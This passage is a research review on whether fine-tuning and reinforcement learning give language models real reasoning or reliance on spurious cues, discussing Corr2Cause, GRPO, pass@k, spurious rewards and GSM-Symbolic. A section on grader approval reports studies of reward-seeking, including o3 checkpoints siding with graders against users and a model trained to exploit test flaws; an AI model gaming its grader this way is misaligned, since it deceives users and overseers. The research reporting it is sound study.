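Preference training does not reliably avoid this problem. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses single responses marked as good or bad. They trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, with an artificial pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The preference methods did better in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning did better on most questions about documents, typically getting 40% to 48% right, compared with 30% to 34% for the preference methods. Accuracy often but not always fell when more examples contained the pattern.

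These scores don't show how much each method relied on the cues, because many of the cues were unlikely to cause wrong answers. In one mathematics dataset, the correct solutions always contained a common word such as "the". A model that learned to include the word in every solution could still get every answer right. Another dataset restricted the answers to numbers from 1 to 5, but one of its examples did this by adding an instruction to divide the result by 20. Ordinary arithmetic still worked, so the model had little reason to guess small numbers. A fairer comparison would use conflict examples.

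### Causal reasoning after fine-tuning

The best-known failure of supervised fine-tuning on a reasoning task comes from Corr2Cause, a benchmark that Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*. In each question, the model must decide whether a causal claim follows from the statistical relations among two to six variables, assuming there are no hidden causes. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Then A and B must both cause C, so the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. If A and B instead correlate but become independent once we know C, there are three possible explanations: A causes C and C causes B, B causes C and C causes A, or C causes both. The same claim is then invalid because it is true only in the first.

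Jin and colleagues generated more than 200,000 questions, of which about 19% had a valid claim. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of valid claims a model finds with the share of its "valid" answers that are right. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 scored 29.1, not far above the 20.4 of random guessing. They fine-tuned 17 older or smaller models and tested them on new questions from the same generator, on the same questions with the claims reworded, and on the same questions with the alphabet reversed, so that A became Z, B became Y and so on.

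| Fine-tuned model | Original questions | Reworded claims | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, first trained on MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

Neither change affects the logic, so the models had not learned a rule that works for any names and wording. One possible cue is the order of the letters. Jin and colleagues numbered the variables and allowed each to cause only those with higher numbers. If the letters followed the same order, a claim that C causes A would never be valid, and a model could reject it without reading the statistics. Reversing the alphabet would make that habit misleading. After the renaming, the best model began to miss most of the valid claims about indirect causes, but it lost much less accuracy on direct causes, so letter order can explain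 only part of the drop.

Many of these models could not write out their reasoning, and none is current. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) got better results on Corr2Cause without fine-tuning. They asked five language models a fixed series of smaller questions based on a standard algorithm, which connects every pair of variables, removes the connections between independent variables, and then works out the directions of those that remain. The improvement held after renaming and rewording. The models could therefore carry out these steps when a prompt supplied them, although fine-tuning on final answers had apparently not taught the steps.

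Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, tried to remove the cue from the fine-tuning data. They had GPT-4o-mini replace the events in each question with symbols, then assigned random letters to the symbols. The letters change from question to question, so they can't predict the answer. Gui and Ji tested this on CLadder, a causal benchmark, and PrOntoQA, a set of simple logic problems, but not on Corr2Cause. Some PrOntoQA problems agree with common sense, while others contradict it or use made-up words. The table gives the PrOntoQA accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after fine-tuning only on problems that agree with common sense.

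| Fine-tuning | Agrees with common sense | Contradicts it | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, answer only | 100 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| Original text, written steps | 100 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Random letters, answer only | 99.3 | 91.5 | 95.5 |
| Random letters, written steps | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |

More data of the same kind did not help when the model gave only an answer. It scored 61.5% on problems that contradict common sense after training on 100 examples, and 58% after training on 90% of the dataset. The model already relied on ordinary knowledge about the world before fine-tuning, and that knowledge still helped predict the answers in the fine-tuning data. Training on written steps did help, as it had in SimpleLogic.

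Random letters helped much more, but Gui and Ji also used GPT-4o-mini to replace the events in the test questions, so the fine-tuned model never saw the words that might have misled it. This is a practical way to get right answers, but it doesn't show that the model had stopped relying on common sense. On CLadder, where common sense was a weaker cue, the method helped with 100 or 200 training examples but had no clear advantage with the full training data.

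*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) reports a larger comparison, on calculating causal effects from given probabilities. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 a little supervised fine-tuning, then continued training it with one of several methods on about 3,500 questions. Each question named the quantity to calculate and also described it in ordinary words. In one test, they removed the sentence that named the quantity.

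| Further training | Quantity named | Name removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.2% | 39.5% |
| Preference methods (DPO and KTO, average) | 54.9% | 30.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (two methods, average) | 92.8% | 89.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy by 19 points when the question named the quantity, but by fewer than 6 when it did not. The model seems to have learned mainly which formula goes with which name. The name correctly identifies the calculation, so it is not a spurious cue, but a model that understood the rest of the question wouldn't need it. The result does not show that all supervised fine-tuning has this limit. The supervised model learned from solutions that another model had written, whereas the reinforcement learning methods repeatedly sampled and scored the model's own solutions, so the methods also differed in the amount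 and kind of practice.

High scores on this benchmark may partly reflect its conventions. In one example from the paper, the chance of a high outcome is 43.58% when traffic congestion is low and 5.11% when it is high. The question is whether, for cases with low congestion, high congestion would have made a high outcome more likely. The natural answer is no, because the chance would have been 38.47 points lower, but the official answer is "yes", with a value of 0.3847. If the other questions of this type use the same formula, a model has to learn an odd convention to get them right. OpenAI's o3 scored 30% on this type without such training and the best model from Chen and colleagues scored 90%, but this difference is poor evidence that their model reasons better about causes.

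### Whether a quick repair is a patch

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) concludes more broadly that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from training and is a "brittle mirage" outside them. The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial tasks, where they could control exactly how the test differed from the training data. Changing the task, problem length or prompt format made the models' reasoning unreliable, but fine-tuning on a small amount of the new kind of data fixed the failures.

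A quick repair may mean that the new examples added one more familiar pattern, which would leave the model just as unreliable on the next change. It may also mean that the model already had most of the necessary procedure and needed only a small correction to apply it. Jain and colleagues used fast relearning as evidence that an old ability had survived, so speed alone can't show that a repair is superficial.

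A better test is whether the repair extends to changes that the new data did not include. BERT passed this test only partly after training on HANS-like sentences, whereas models that learned false arithmetic from bare expressions also applied it to word problems. Fine-tuning can therefore produce either a narrow fix or a more general change, even with similar amounts of data. The mirage experiments show that small models can fail outside their training data, but they are weak evidence about large pretrained models, which have many more procedures that fine-tuning could draw on.

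### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) provides the strongest evidence that networks often learn the core feature despite a cue. The earlier layers of a classifier turn the input into internal features, and the last layer weights and adds these to choose an answer. The method keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains the last one on a small set of data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. This often makes the classifier much more accurate on conflict examples. Since the earlier layers don't change, they must already have contained usable information about the core feature, and the original classifier gave the cue too much weight.

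This result means we can't tell from a failure on conflict examples, such as BERT's 16% on HANS, whether the network lacked the information or failed to use it. Newer models showed a similar pattern on biographies, where they could recognise occupations as soon as Matton and colleagues deleted the cue.

Retraining the last layer did not work for Lubana and colleagues, whose retrained network scored only 27% when the box was in a random place. But their fine-tuning images had no boxes, so the training could not penalise the last layer for relying on them. Balanced data would have included boxes in positions that did not match the object. The result is therefore better evidence about fine-tuning on clean data than about retraining the last layer.

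Even successful retraining leaves the cue represented in the earlier layers, and later training could give it more weight again. The method also can't help when those layers lack the core feature, as in the networks trained with a perfectly reliable box. It is less clear what would correspond to the last layer in a long chain of reasoning, since the model uses the same layers to write every step.

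### When fine-tuning changes what a model relies on

The simple model with weights w₁ and w₂ shows how the main conditions interact. Let the answer be +1 or −1, and let the core feature x₂ always equal it. The cue x₁ is also +1 or −1, and it agrees with the answer on a share p of the fine-tuning data. The model starts as a pure cue-follower, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. If training reduces half the squared error with learning rate η, the weight on the cue after n steps is

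w₁ = (1 − 2η(1 − p))ⁿ

and the weight on the core feature is 1 − w₁. With η = 0.001 and balanced data (p = 0.5), the weight on the cue falls to about 0.37 after 1,000 steps. If the cue is right 95% of the time, it is still about 0.90, and reaching 0.37 takes 10,000 steps. A learning rate ten times smaller has the same effect as ten times fewer steps. If the cue is always right, the weight never changes, however long training lasts.

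If the cue is absent, x₁ is zero and its weight never changes either. Balanced data are therefore better than data without the cue for reducing the model's reliance on it. For example, fine-tuning data meant to reduce reliance on users' opinions should include many opinions, both right and wrong.

Real networks depart from this calculation in several ways. A large learning rate can disrupt a network's use of a cue even when the cue is absent from the fine-tuning data, because features share parameters. This happened in the image classifiers. Pretraining also affects the result. Jain and colleagues' models avoided a cue that was 80% reliable when pretraining had given them enough practice at counting the right letter. Balanced data are not enough if the core feature is too hard to learn from answers alone, as it was in SimpleLogic.

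The hardest condition to meet is knowing which cues to balance. Researchers can balance known cues, such as a box, a user's remark or the names of variables, but for a large collection of reasoning problems they would have to find the cues first.

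## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning or sharpen what the base model has?

Developers can balance training data only for cues that someone has already found. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards might not require anyone to find the cues first. The model writes its own solutions, and an automatic check rejects wrong answers, whatever caused them. Across many kinds of task, relying on a narrow cue should therefore earn less reward than using a method that works. Models trained this way also handled the causal-effect questions far better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning when the researchers removed the name of the quantity.

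Reinforcement learning might fail to teach a model to reason, because it can reward only solutions that the model already writes and usually checks only the final answer. Most of the research is about whether this training teaches a base model new reasoning or makes it use its existing reasoning more often.

### What the reward can teach

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method in this research, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem. A solution receives a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then computes an advantage for each solution,

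A = (r − r̄)/σ

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Solutions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing about that problem.

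A problem is therefore useful only when its group contains both right and wrong solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often this happens if each of G independent attempts succeeds with probability p:

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is more than 99% for a problem that the model solves half the time, 7.7% for one it solves 1% of the time, and 0.08% for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts. The model therefore gets the least training from the problems that most require new reasoning.

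Checking only the final answer can also teach a model to rely on a cue instead of a sound method. Suppose the cue gives the right answer on 90% of the training problems, while the sound method gets 60% right because the model makes mistakes in applying it. Training then favours the cue, unless the training set includes enough other kinds of problem on which the cue fails.

### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

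To find out what training adds, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k gives a rough idea of which problems the model can solve at all, because even rare successes count. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a model that solves a problem in 1% of samples has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries.

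Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. For example, a base model might solve one test problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and after training solve them in 60% and 0.1%. Average accuracy, or pass@1, rises from 6% to 30%. But in 256 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would have only a 23% chance of solving the second.

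Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500, which has 500 easier competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

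| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Accuracy on Omni-MATH nearly tripled, but with 256 tries per problem, the share of problems the trained model solved was about five percentage points lower than the base model's. Most of that loss came late in training, since the two models were still within about a point of each other on both tests at step 150. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training did not expand the range of problems the model could solve than that training must narrow it.

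Yue and colleagues also compared individual problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 problems, a base model solved 23 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. For two problems, they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions and found the solutions typical of the base model's own output. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model sample solutions the base model can already produce more efficiently, and that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve.

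### What pass@k leaves out

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of 25 such problems in a school mathematics test and for five of six in AIME, leaving out one ambiguous case.

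Their standard may have been lenient. In one of the two base-model solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. In training, this solution would have earned the full reward. But guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appeared in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests.

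No finite number of attempts, k, can show that a model is unable to solve a problem rather than very unlikely to solve it. If a model fails all 256 attempts, its success rate is probably below about 1.2%, but it could still be above zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution if k were astronomically large, but they consider the values they use, up to 1,024, realistic.

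### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested which tokens in a solution account for the gain from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated solutions by sampling from the base model, except where the two models' most probable next tokens differed, where they used the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and this recovered 90.5% of the gain. That 4% is about 250 tokens in an average solution, which is more than the phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle suggests.

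| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model consistently began its solutions with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with this word recovered 35% of the gain, even though the word has no mathematical content. It probably leads the base model into a style of long solution that the model had already learned, which would be sharpening.

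Inserting "Wait" by rule had the opposite effect and more than halved accuracy, even though the trained model wrote it about 5.7 times per solution, often before checking a step, and the base model only 0.3 times. So the gain depended on the model choosing suitable places for words that accompany careful work, not simply on using them. In the successful solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined, most of the replaced tokens were ordinary changes of wording, so it is hard to tell which replacements mattered.

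With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly missed significance. Training seems to have taught the model useful choices but also made its solutions more alike, and the trained model's pass@256 reflects both effects. Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that the choices were new, since the base model might also have made them occasionally.

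### How better steps bring new problems within reach

If a problem takes M steps and the model gets each right with independent probability s, it solves the whole problem with probability sᴹ. In a five-step example from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), raising s from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the chance of success from 0.24% (0.3⁵) to 17% (0.7⁵). Making each step more reliable can therefore take a model from almost never solving a problem to solving it about one time in six. The effect is larger for problems with more steps.

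Wang and colleagues tested this with four artificial calculation systems. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and each number is a move forwards or backwards. Adding "forwards ad" (3) to "backwards ef" (−33) gives "backwards ec" (−30). They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight. The average success rate on these newly solvable chains was about 60%.

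Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but whether it counts as new depends on k, the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would probably fail 128 times in a row, but would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues would then count the problem as already within the base model's reach. The two groups partly disagree about how to describe the same kind of change, but their results also differ, because the trained models in Wang and colleagues' experiments kept a clear advantage even with many attempts.

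Some of that advantage may have come from learning to write answers in the exact form the check required, since the average reward started near zero and rose sharply. Training also made Llama and Gemma models less accurate at some single operations they had done well before.

More reliable steps don't help if the model never reaches a right answer on any training problem. Cai and colleagues addressed this by adding a few solutions written by a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 solutions per problem to find the problems at or just beyond the model's limit. They fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 teacher solutions, then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Summed across the five models, 226 of the 538 test problems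 that the base models had left unsolved became solvable, while 38 that the base models had solved became unsolved.

This is good evidence that a training process that includes reinforcement learning can help a model solve problems it previously could not. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because Cai and colleagues did not compare their method with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone. Some of their starting scores were also suspiciously low. They measured 20.3% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 before training, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for the model's base version on the same test. The prompt, length limit or answer format may have lowered the starting score, in which case part of the gain came from overcoming that problem.

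### Gains from random rewards

If a reward contains no information about the answer, any improvement must come from something the model could already do. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common earlier answer | 27.1 |
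| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards raise and lower the probability of each kind of solution equally on average, so their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a limit in GRPO on how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before GRPO stops pushing it up, while one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. The limit therefore favours whatever the model already tends to write. When they removed the limit, random rewards no longer improved the model consistently.

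One such habit in this model was writing Python code in its solutions, even though it could not run the code. It did so in 65% of solutions before training and in over 90% afterwards. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

The same habit hurt accuracy in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it. Rewarding right answers made that model use code less. Rewarding correctness can thus favor the more accurate of two habits, while random rewards tend to reinforce whichever is already more common. In Llama and OLMo models, random rewards brought little improvement or lowered accuracy.

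Recalling memorised answers may be another such habit. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to data contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards activate memorisation shortcuts in particular layers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasises how the limit on updates affects the variety of outputs. It used training problems that it considers absent from Qwen's training data, but Qwen could still have memorised the test questions.

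Shao and colleagues' results on newer questions are partly consistent with memorisation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The newer problems may also have been harder. In either case, Shao and colleagues are right to warn against drawing conclusions about reinforcement learning from Qwen models alone. This also limits what Yue and colleagues' results show, since most of their models were from the Qwen2.5 family.

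### Written steps that make no difference to the answer

Rewarding a model for its final answer gives it no direct incentive to use the steps it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use those steps. They cut each chain of thought off at every token, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. If the answer was about as probable near the start of the chain as at the end, the text in between had made little difference. They also checked whether another model could work out the answer from the written steps without seeing the question.

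Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including geometry, number puzzles and rearranging matrices. On 19 tasks, the model's written steps became less important to its answer, and on 17 they became less sufficient for another model to reach that answer. Importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended low, training the model to answer directly, with no written steps, worked about as well.

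This shows that accuracy can rise without the written reasoning contributing, but not that the model used a misleading cue. The small arithmetic models discussed earlier also stopped relying on their written steps but still applied the right rule internally. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model uses shortcuts on tasks such as rearranging matrices, and conflict examples could test this. The problem also seems fixable, since a little supervised fine-tuning on good solutions before reinforcement learning raised both measures. Adding a reward for these measures also raised them, without reducing accuracy.

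### Learning what the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning also introduces its own correlational feature, the approval of the grader (whatever assigns the reward). During training, doing what users want and doing what the grader rewards usually lead to the same output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the two conflict. It defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what the model believes the grader prefers.

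They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents stated that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents stated the reverse. They then measured how much more often the first copy wrote comprehensions. If the first copy used them in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points, meaning that the model tended to follow the graders' preferences. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap.

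Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The later versions sided with the grader against both users and developers more than the earlier ones did. In conflicts between other authorities, the gaps stayed near zero, so the later versions had not simply become easier to influence with invented documents. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a separate example, a late version answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and shown a stray note indicating that a grader rewarded even ones.

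The method also worked on models with known habits. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to exploit flaws in its tests. That version's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 results come from one run without safety training, so they show how such a run can change a model but not how a released model would behave.

Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, propose a mathematical account of how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. This is plausible because, if 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced by just 100 updates, while working out what the grader rewards can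 be reinforced by all 10,000.

Sound reasoning can also be rewarded in all 10,000 environments. The argument that task variety favors reasoning therefore holds against narrow cues, but not against seeking the grader's approval, which can be rewarded in every environment too. Separating sound reasoning from approval-seeking would require training tasks where what the grader seems to prefer is a poor guide to the actual reward, and these are difficult to build.

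### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could settle whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning by defining in advance which problems are beyond the base model's reach. If the base model fails all 100,000 attempts at a problem, its success rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. If reinforcement learning, without any teacher's solutions, then raised the rate to 10%, the increase would be more than 3,000-fold, and whether to call it sharpening would matter little in practice. The test would need several model families, newly written problems, and a check on every step, such as a formal proof, to exclude lucky answers.

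Such a test would still not show whether training had changed what the model relies on. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a base model on the same problems with a known cue, one by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised fine-tuning. They could then compare the gap in accuracy between ordinary and conflict examples for each copy and the base model. If the gap shrank only after reinforcement learning, they could conclude that training with a check on answers had reduced the model's reliance on the cue, while training on a fixed set of solutions had not.

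The existing experiments mostly used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and short training runs, so we can infer little from them about the systems that solved open problems in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic could learn more by testing the base versions of those systems with the same problems, proof checker and amount of compute.

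## Do lower scores on altered questions show missing reasoning?

When researchers don't know which cue a model may be using, they can't compare ordinary and conflict examples. Many instead change a question in ways that shouldn't matter and check whether the model's score falls. The rule for adding two prices doesn't depend on who is shopping or what the prices are. So if a model does worse after researchers change the names or numbers, or add an irrelevant remark, it supposedly wasn't following the rule.

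Like the earlier formula for measuring reliance on a cue, this inference assumes that the altered questions are as hard as the originals. It also assumes that both versions mean the same thing and that the drop in scores is too large to be due to chance. In the best-known experiments, at least one of these assumptions is doubtful.

### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. They turned 100 test questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks, and restricted the values so that answers stayed sensible, for example by requiring a whole number of people. Each template produced 50 variants, for 5,000 questions in all. They tested 25 models, mostly open ones with 2 to 27 billion parameters, giving each eight worked examples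 in the prompt.

They also made questions harder by adding clauses. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A longer version adds a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the longest also adds a 25% discount on bills above $10.

The last test, GSM-NoOp, used questions with an added remark that was meant to be irrelevant. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

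The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (fine-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (fine-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

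Phi-3-mini's score fell the most. It scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and about 65 points lower when the questions included an irrelevant remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to copy the steps in their training data.

The three kinds of change differ in how well they test for missing reasoning. Extra clauses require extra calculations, so even a model that followed the rules would make more mistakes. New names and numbers are a fairer test, but they lowered scores much less, and GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Scores fell most when the questions included remarks meant to be irrelevant, so the conclusion depends mostly on whether those remarks really were.

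Some of the published figures also look wrong. Llama 3 8B and its fine-tuned version have identical scores on four of the five altered tests, although they differ by 13 points on the original 100 questions. If the table is right, Llama 3 8B improved by almost 14 points when the names and numbers changed, which seems less likely than a copying error.

### How much scores vary by chance

A score on a small test is only an estimate. If a model would answer a share A of such questions correctly in the long run, its score on n independent questions has a standard error of

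√(A(1 − A)/n)

If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on a 100-question test has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the model will score between 84% and 96%. A 4-point drop from one such test to another could easily be due to chance.

GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 variants form 50 sets of 100, each with one question from every template, like the original set. Phi-3-mini averaged 80.7% on these sets, with a standard deviation of 2.94 points. Its original score of 85.0% is about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, which isn't unusual. Gemma 2 9B's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above its average, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

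The significance test that Mirzadeh and colleagues used gives a very different result because it treats the original score as exact. The average of 50 sets has a standard error of about 2.94/√50, or 0.4 points, so Phi-3-mini's fall of 4.3 points looks like ten standard errors. But the original score comes from only 100 questions and is uncertain by about 3 points. In a later version of their paper, the researchers acknowledge that critics prefer a test that allows for this uncertainty, and that the falls are not statistically significant under that test.

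Nearly all of the 25 models did worse on the variants, but this is much weaker evidence than 25 independent experiments would be, because the models all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than a typical variant, nearly every model would do slightly worse on the variants.

### Changed names and numbers, reanalysed

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the names-and-numbers test on 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives every template its own difficulty, so that 50 variants of one problem don't count as 50 independent questions. For template i, with P as the probability of a correct answer, it is

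log(P/(1 − P)) = b + uᵢ + βV

Here b is a baseline, uᵢ is the template's own contribution, and V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The quantity e^β is an odds ratio; a value of 0.5, for example, lowers a 90% chance of success (odds of 9 to 1) to 82% (4.5 to 1).

Długosz and colleagues tested each of the 20 models separately and found a statistically significant fall in score for eight. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear significant by chance even if nothing had changed. After a correction for this, only phi-2's fall, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

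The other 19 models may still have been affected. Scores fell for all but one of the 20 models, with an average fall of 5.3 points across all 20, and 100 original questions are too few to detect a fall of that size reliably. If we treat the two versions of a test as independent samples, we would need about 680 questions in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%. The reanalysis shows that the original experiment was weak evidence of a general effect, but it doesn't rule the effect out.

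Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. Models often make more mistakes with larger numbers, as would a person doing mental arithmetic. After the researchers allowed for the size of the numbers, the fall was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. This does not show that larger numbers explained those four falls. The odds ratio for gemma-2b moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of the estimated effect remained but the estimate became less certain. For Phi-3.5-mini it moved further, from 0.33 to 0.59.

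The evidence about arithmetic is better for phi-2. When the researchers had it write a short Python program for each problem and ran the program on a computer, its accuracy was 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so its 20-point fall disappeared. The model could apparently still work out which operations a problem required when the names and numbers were new, but couldn't always carry them out. That counts as a failure of reasoning only if reasoning includes doing the arithmetic correctly.

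Two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, scored significantly lower on the altered questions only with the original prompt, and controlling for larger numbers did not remove the drop. The researchers found no explanation for this except learned patterns, though they add that extreme sensitivity to prompt format could produce the same result.

The study's scores often differ from the published ones for the same models, by as much as 27 points on the variants. The largest difference is for Llama 3 8B, the model with the suspicious figures. The study covers only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and does not test the irrelevant remarks.

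### Whether the irrelevant remarks were irrelevant

Details in school problems usually matter, so someone who reads that five kiwis were smaller than average may reasonably wonder why the question mentions it. Other examples from Mirzadeh and colleagues are more ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but the word "if" suggests that the donation should affect the calculation, and both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39.

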